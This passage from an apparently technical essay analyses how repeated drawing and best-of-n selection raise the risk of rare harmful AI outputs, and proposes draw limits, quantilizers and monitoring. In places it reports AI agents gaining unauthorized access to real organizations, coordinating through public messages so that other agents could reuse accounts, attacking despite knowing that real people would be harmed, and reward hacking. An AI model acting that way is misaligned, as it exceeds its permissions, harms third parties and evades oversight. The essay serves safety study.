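The last row comes from the rule of three, and 44 clean runs cannot show that the other models are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity. The 122 runs provide less information than 122 independent tests would, so the true interval is wider than 4% to 15%.

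The test conditions also differed from ordinary use in ways that made incidents more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Some runs had a faulty prompt that made the task appear unsolvable within the agent's limits, although agents also misbehaved in some runs without this fault. The agents had no instructions to avoid social engineering, and the runs had no live monitoring. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

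Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports on a much larger review, in which Anthropic examined 141,006 of its own cyber test runs and found three where a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to real organizations. That is one in 47,000, nearly 4,000 times lower than AISI's rate. However, Anthropic's agents were supposed to be in sealed environments and could reach real targets only where a configuration error had left an opening. The rate among runs with such an opening must be higher, but the published figures do not show by how much. Interpreting a per-run rate requires knowing how many runs gave the system an opportunity to do harm.

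Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated AISI's challenge in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently attacked, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results, which is another reason not to read much into the 44 clean runs.

### Harms and inputs outside the tests

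All these methods need someone to specify the harm first. Williams and colleagues partly address this by having an automated audit search the simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, and they found that it would have caught calculator hacking before release. Calculator hacking is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one, so this result is little evidence that the audit would catch rare ones. Tests of single outputs also miss harms that take years to appear and joint harms, such as the harm from the two plans that each drop one supplier.

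The mix of inputs can also change after testing. If no kind of input becomes more than r times as common in use as it was in testing, the limit rises from 3/N to at most 3r/N, by the same argument as for the quantilizer. After 3 million clean tests, a tenfold increase in one risky kind of request raises the limit to one in 100,000. But r is infinite for a kind of input that never appeared in testing. If such inputs make up 1% of use, harm could occur in up to about 1% of cases, however many tests came out clean.

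Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts, and Davidov and colleagues assume that new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. Williams and colleagues tested forecasts from one release to the next, but use changed only moderately between those releases, and they caution that a model with new abilities could receive requests unlike any in the old conversations. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models. After the incident, it concluded that it had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

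## Setting a limit on draws and keeping to it

An operator can use an upper estimate of the base rate of harm to set a limit on selection. The organisation must also decide how much harm it will accept in a year, because no test can determine that. Suppose the company that runs the planning assistant accepts 0.1 harmful plans a year, or one every ten years on average.

### Working out the limit

The procedure has six steps.

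1. State the tolerable harm per year, H, as an expected number of harmful outputs.
2. Estimate the base rate of harm, r, and use the upper end of the estimate.
3. Count the uses per year, U, meaning every output that anyone acts on, in all offices and by all copies.
4. Count the draws behind each use, n, including those that people or software discard.
5. Solve for the largest n/q that keeps expected harm within H.
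6. Record every draw, and have the software refuse any draw beyond the limit.

The expected harm in a year is at most U·(n/q)·r, so the fifth step gives

n/q ≤ H/(U·r).

The table uses H = 0.1 and a base rate of one in a million.

| Uses per year | Largest n/q | Strongest selection with one draw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | Top 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | Top 1% |
| 10,000 | 10 | Top 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | None |

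At 100,000 uses, the company can meet the target only by copying what careful planners do. At a million uses, even careful planners would produce one harmful plan a year, so no choice of n and q meets the target.

The limit is only as reliable as the estimate of r. If the estimate rests on 300,000 harmless plans, the rule of three supports a rate of one in 100,000, not one in a million, and the limit for 1,000 uses falls from 100 to 10. The estimate also applies only to the settings used in the tests, including the temperature, which flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer one time in a million and a harmless one otherwise. Doubling the temperature replaces each probability by its square root and rescales, so the harmful answer now appears about one time in 1,000, even with a single draw. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines a temperature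 adjustment with several weighted judges, and calibrating the weights reduced reward hacking in visual question answering and mathematics. An operator who adopts such a method has to estimate r again at the new temperature.

Requests rarely take the same number of draws, so a yearly allowance is easier to run than a fixed n. The allowance is H/r, here 100,000, and each draw from the top fraction q uses up 1/q of it, whether or not anyone keeps the result. This works because every harmful output was first a harmful draw, and each draw is harmful with probability at most r/q. At q = 0.1, the company may make 10,000 draws a year. The software only has to count draws, so nobody needs to know how picky the managers are. A limit per request is still useful, because a manager who used all 10,000 draws on one plan could end up with a harmful plan 10% of the time.

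Some draws count more than once toward the limit. If 100 branches follow the same plan, each draw used to choose that plan counts 100 times. If plans can cause harm in combination, their ratios multiply, and the limit has to cover the whole series as a single option.

### Spending the allowance well

Repeated drawing uses a given limit inefficiently. The table compares four procedures, each with a density-ratio cap of 100, assuming the judge ranks by the quantilizer's own score.

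| Procedure | Average position from the top | Outputs below the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One draw from the top 1% | 0.50% | 0% |
| Random pick from the best 10 of 1,000 | 0.55% | 12% |
| Best of 10 from the top 10% | 0.91% | 35% |
| Best of 100 from the base distribution | 0.99% | 37% |

One draw from the top 2% has an average position of 1%, about the same as best-of-100, but its cap is 50 and best-of-100's is 100. By Taylor's optimality theorem, a selector does best when it uses the full cap on every option it keeps, and best-of-100 reaches its cap only for the very top options.

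*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) derives the same selector by maximizing a learned score minus a penalty on any probability above M times the model's own. The solution is one draw from the top 1/M of the model's outputs, which is a quantilizer, though the paper does not use the name. The penalty has to be at least as large as the highest possible score. If it is smaller, moving probability from a poor option to an excellent one may gain more score than the penalty for exceeding the cap takes away.

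Their practical version, the second row of the table, picks at random from the best N/M draws out of N, and its win rate stays within 1/N of the exact quantilizer's. They also claim that the total variation distance between the two distributions, the largest difference in the probability of any event, is at most 1/N. This second bound cannot be right, because with N = M = 100 the procedure is best-of-100, and 37% of its outputs are ones the exact quantilizer would never produce.

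Operators may also want to keep M below the harm limit to protect output quality. In the same analysis, the loss in win rate from a faulty judge is at most proportional to M times the judge's error rate on pairs of ordinary outputs. If the judge misranks one pair in 1,000, that product is already 10% at M = 100.

Sriraman and Block still expect best-of-n to remain the usual method, because with a well-chosen n it is nearly optimal for win rate. That result is little evidence about rare harm. Their proof relies on the fact that errors on a very small set of outputs hardly change a win rate, and a harm limit is meant to contain those errors.

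### One committed draw, or a veto

The simplest safeguard is a single draw that nobody can repeat. The software can fix the random number for each request in advance, for example by deriving it from the request's serial number and a secret key. Pressing the regenerate button then returns the same plan. A user can still get a new draw by rewording the request, so the software has to log that as another draw. With only one draw, the company can't replace a poor plan or use what the manager knows that the score leaves out.

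A veto lets the manager use some of that knowledge and adds almost no risk. She sees one plan and may reject it, but if she does, the software does not draw again and somebody writes a plan by hand. Option a then takes effect with probability Q(a)·A(a), where A(a) is the probability that she accepts it. Since A(a) is at most 1, no option becomes more likely than it was in the single draw. When a manager keeps regenerating, the limit rises because it is divided by the acceptance rate p, but a veto on a single draw involves no such division.

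Suppose the assistant draws from the top 1% for 1,000 requests a year, and the manager accepts one plan in ten. If she can only accept or veto each plan, about 100 assistant plans take effect and the limit on expected harm stays at 0.1 harmful plans a year. People write the other 900 or so plans, which add at most 0.001, provided the writers work as careful planners would and do not copy the rejected drafts. If she regenerates each plan until she is satisfied, 1,000 assistant plans take effect and the limit rises to one harmful plan a year.

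Each plan the reviewer accepts could still have up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, ten times the single-draw limit, because her taste may favour harmful plans. The veto limits the total yearly risk by reducing the number of plans used. But a picky reviewer rejects most of the assistant's output, which creates pressure to allow one more try. If a manager can refile a rejected request under a new number, she can keep drawing new plans.

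### Soft best-of-n

In soft best-of-n, the judge's ranking influences the choice without deciding it. The system draws n outputs and picks one at random, with each output's chance proportional to e^(score/λ). The temperature λ here belongs to the selection step and not to the model. A small λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a large λ gives a random pick from the n outputs. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) derives the exact output probabilities, and the formula implies a cap on the density ratio. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and w stands for e^(1/λ), the largest possible ratio is

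n·w/(w + n − 1).

Soft best-of-n caps how many times more likely an output can become than in a single draw. The cap is never more than n or w, where w = e^(1/λ) for scores between 0 and 1. With 100 draws, it is 2.7 at λ = 1, 60 at λ = 0.2 and nearly 100 at λ = 0.1. As the number of draws grows, the cap at λ = 0.2 levels off at 148, whereas the cap for ordinary best-of-n keeps growing. Soft best-of-n is therefore useful when an operator can fix λ but not n. If scores have no upper limit, only the cap of n remains.

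The method lowers the scores of the outputs. To keep the ratio below 100 for any number of draws and any spread of scores between 0 and 1, λ has to be about 0.22. If the scores are evenly spread, the average output is 21% from the top, and the largest ratio is only 4.7. An operator who first converts scores to percentile ranks knows the spread and can set λ to 0.01, which gives a largest ratio of 100 and an average position 1% from the top. That average is no better than best-of-100 and twice as far from the top as one draw from the top 1%.

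Khalaf and colleagues propose a related method, best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of draws to one plus a random number from a Poisson distribution and keeps the best output. Its largest density ratio equals its average number of draws, so an average of 100 draws caps the ratio at 100 and gives an average position of 1%. They designed it to get the highest score for a given KL divergence, and it nearly does.

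Soft best-of-n can help when the judge's highest scores are wrong, because it does not always pick the top-scoring output. Best-of-Poisson always keeps its highest-scoring draw, so true quality can still fall as the average number of draws grows. Khalaf and colleagues tune both methods for average quality, so the limit on harm has to be set separately, where this tuning cannot raise it. They also multiply the score by λ, while *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* divides by it, so a setting of 10 means strong selection in their paper and almost none in the other.

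### Why a KL cap leaves rare harms open

Developers who train a model against a judge usually limit the KL divergence from the original model. A cap of M on the density ratio implies a KL divergence of at most log M, because an average of logarithms cannot exceed the largest one. But a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small density ratio. Raising the probability of an event from r to α adds only about α·log(α/r) to the divergence when α is small, and this can be small even if α/r is enormous.

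The table shows the highest probability that a harm can reach under each of three caps, set at the values that best-of-100 reaches: 100 for the density ratio, 49 for the χ² divergence and 3.6 nats for the KL divergence. The χ² divergence is the average density ratio over the procedure's outputs, minus one. Its value of 49 comes from Mroueh's formula, (n−1)²/(2n−1).

| Base rate of the harm | Ratio cap | χ² cap | KL cap |
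|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 31% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 0.02% | 20% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0007% | 15% |

Under the ratio cap, a harm that starts out a thousand times rarer stays a thousand times rarer. Under the KL cap, the same change only lowers its worst-case probability from 31% to 20%. If rarer harms are also worse, so that a one-in-a-billion disaster does a thousand times as much harm as a one-in-a-million one, the two have the same expected harm under the base distribution. The KL cap then permits over 600 times more expected harm from the rarer disaster. The permitted expected harm grows without limit as disasters become rarer and larger, even though the divergence never exceeds 3.6 nats.

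To also keep the probability of a one-in-a-million harm below one in 10,000, an operator would have to tighten the KL cap to 0.00036 nats. A quantilizer with that divergence discards only the worst 0.04% of options, so it does almost no useful selection.

The χ² cap falls between the other two, since the highest probability of harm it allows shrinks with the square root of the base rate. In training experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a χ² penalty often prevented reward hacking better than a KL penalty. They attribute this to χ² penalizing unusual actions more heavily. A cap on total variation is much worse than any of these. A 1% cap lets any harm reach a probability of 1%, however rare it was under the base distribution, and Cohen and colleagues point out that such a cap fails even when the base distribution imitates the trusted person perfectly.

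Training may lead a model to cheat in ways that a KL cap doesn't prevent. The heavy-tail result proves only that rare, extreme cheating can add little divergence, but Kwa and colleagues also argue that a model under a fixed cap can raise its score by making each rare instance of cheating more extreme. To stay within the cap, it can cheat less often or lower the quality of its ordinary answers. They expect that quality would usually fall, because at high scores lowering it would reduce the score less than cheating less often would. This is a toy model, and they did not observe the effect in training.

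Capping a selector's KL divergence from an imitator also doesn't limit its divergence from the person being imitated. Cohen and colleagues prove that a selector and a trusted person can both be close to the imitator while the selector is infinitely far from the person. Suppose the person never takes some action, the imitator and the selector each take it 1% of the time, and otherwise all three act alike. The selector's divergence from the imitator is zero and the person's is 0.01 nats, but the selector's divergence from the person is infinite. Density-ratio caps do combine, by multiplication. If the selector takes any action at most ten times as often as the imitator, and the imitator takes it at most five times as often as the person, then the selector takes it at most 50 times as often as the person. However, imitation training does not guarantee the cap between the imitator and the person.

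Developers can apply a KL cap throughout training, and it allows a higher average score for the same divergence. A density-ratio cap holds by construction for a selector that samples from the base distribution, but nobody can verify it by sampling a trained model, because the outputs that break it almost never appear. An operator who uses a trained model should treat it as a new base distribution, estimate its rate of harm, and start counting draws from there.

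### Signs that a limit has failed

Computing bills can reveal regenerations that are missing from the log. If a typical plan takes 2,000 units of text to write and the log lists 1,000 plans, the company should have paid for about two million units. If it was billed for 40 million, it drew an average of 20 times per plan, and a limit of one harmful plan in 10,000 has become one in 500.

A falling acceptance rate has the same effect more gradually. If managers go from accepting half of the plans to accepting one in ten, the average number of draws per request rises from two to ten and the limit on harm rises fivefold, even though the number of finished plans stays the same. The log should therefore include draws per request every month. Under a veto, a falling acceptance rate doesn't change the limit, but it is a sign that people may soon look for ways around the rule.

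The scores of the plans in use can also reveal hidden selection. With one draw from the top 1%, a plan's position is spread evenly between 0 and 1%, so about two plans in 20 should fall in the top 0.1%. If managers secretly keep the highest-scoring of ten draws, about 13 in 20 will. Without such selection, seven or more would fall there only about one time in 400, so even a sample of 20 can give strong evidence. The check requires the software to record each plan's position when it is drawn. It misses selection by any standard unrelated to the score, which leaves the positions evenly spread but raises the limit on harm just as much.

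### Can anyone count the draws?

A skeptic can object that the whole procedure depends on the total number of draws, which nobody knows. One person can hold several accounts, ask three providers the same question, or run a downloadable model on a private computer with no log.

A limit on draws is best enforced where outputs take effect, because people can generate more outputs elsewhere. A company's purchasing system, for example, can refuse any plan that lacks a record number from the selector's log. An employee can still submit a plan generated elsewhere, but as an outside plan, which gets the same review as any unfamiliar proposal. The employee could present it as his own work, so the record-number check does not remove the risk. It does mean that the company claims the safety guarantee only for plans whose draws it has counted.

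When an operator can limit draws but not a user's choice of provider, the providers' limits add up. If three providers each allow 20 draws per request, a user has at most 60, and the operator can set a valid limit by assuming the user takes all 60, provided that each provider's model has a known rate of harm. Using multiple accounts multiplies this total. A provider that can't link accounts can still bound the total for all its users, because they can't select from more outputs than it generated.

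A draw limit can't be enforced on a downloadable model, because no developer can stop a user from drawing 100,000 times and keeping the one harmful result. With a harm rate of one in 100,000 per draw, about 69,000 draws give an even chance of at least one harmful output, which costs about $700 at a cent per draw. Anyone who claims that such a model is safe because harmful outputs are rare therefore has to state how many draws they assume. Protection against a user who wants the harmful output has to come from a far lower harm rate or from limits on what one output can do. A draw limit is more effective against accidental selection inside an organisation, where most users would accept a rule but have no reason to notice how many drafts they discard.

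### Does the limit discard useful work?

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting how strongly an agent optimizes would significantly reduce its performance, because the limit restricts planning and execution everywhere, and that the safety benefit probably would not justify the loss. Sriraman and Block also concede that their capped selector may be too conservative in practice.

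Lowering the cap reduces scores less than the size of the cut suggests, because each tenfold increase in the cap raises the average score by less than the one before. If scores follow a bell curve, one draw from the top 10% averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, one from the top 1% averages 2.67, and one from the top 0.1% averages 3.37. Lowering the cap from 1,000 to 100 therefore reduces the average score by 0.7 standard deviations and cuts the limit on harm by 90%. Some of that lost score may not have reflected real quality, since true quality often peaks and then falls as selection gets stronger.

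The restriction can also vary between plans. The company with an allowance of 100,000 could give 900 routine plans a ratio of 10 and its 100 most important plans a ratio of 910. On the same bell curve, this works better than giving every plan a ratio of 100 if each important plan matters more than about twelve times as much as a routine one.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers another restriction that does not affect short-term performance. Developers can train an agent without feedback from outcomes beyond a short horizon, so that it has no incentive to build elaborate plans. One such method avoided multi-step reward hacking in tests with language-model agents. This training addresses schemes that need many steps to succeed, but it does not help with a single plan that scores well because it skips safety checks, so a company could need both restrictions.

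The objection is strongest at 100,000 uses a year, where the limit allows no selection and the assistant only imitates careful planners. A check that catches nine in ten harmful plans would raise the permitted ratio from 1 to 10, but only if it still catches nine in ten among the highest-scoring plans. The company can also test the selected plans directly. If 3 million of them prove harmless, it can keep selecting at that strength even if the worst-case formula gives a lower limit. This takes no more tests than establishing a base rate of one in a million.
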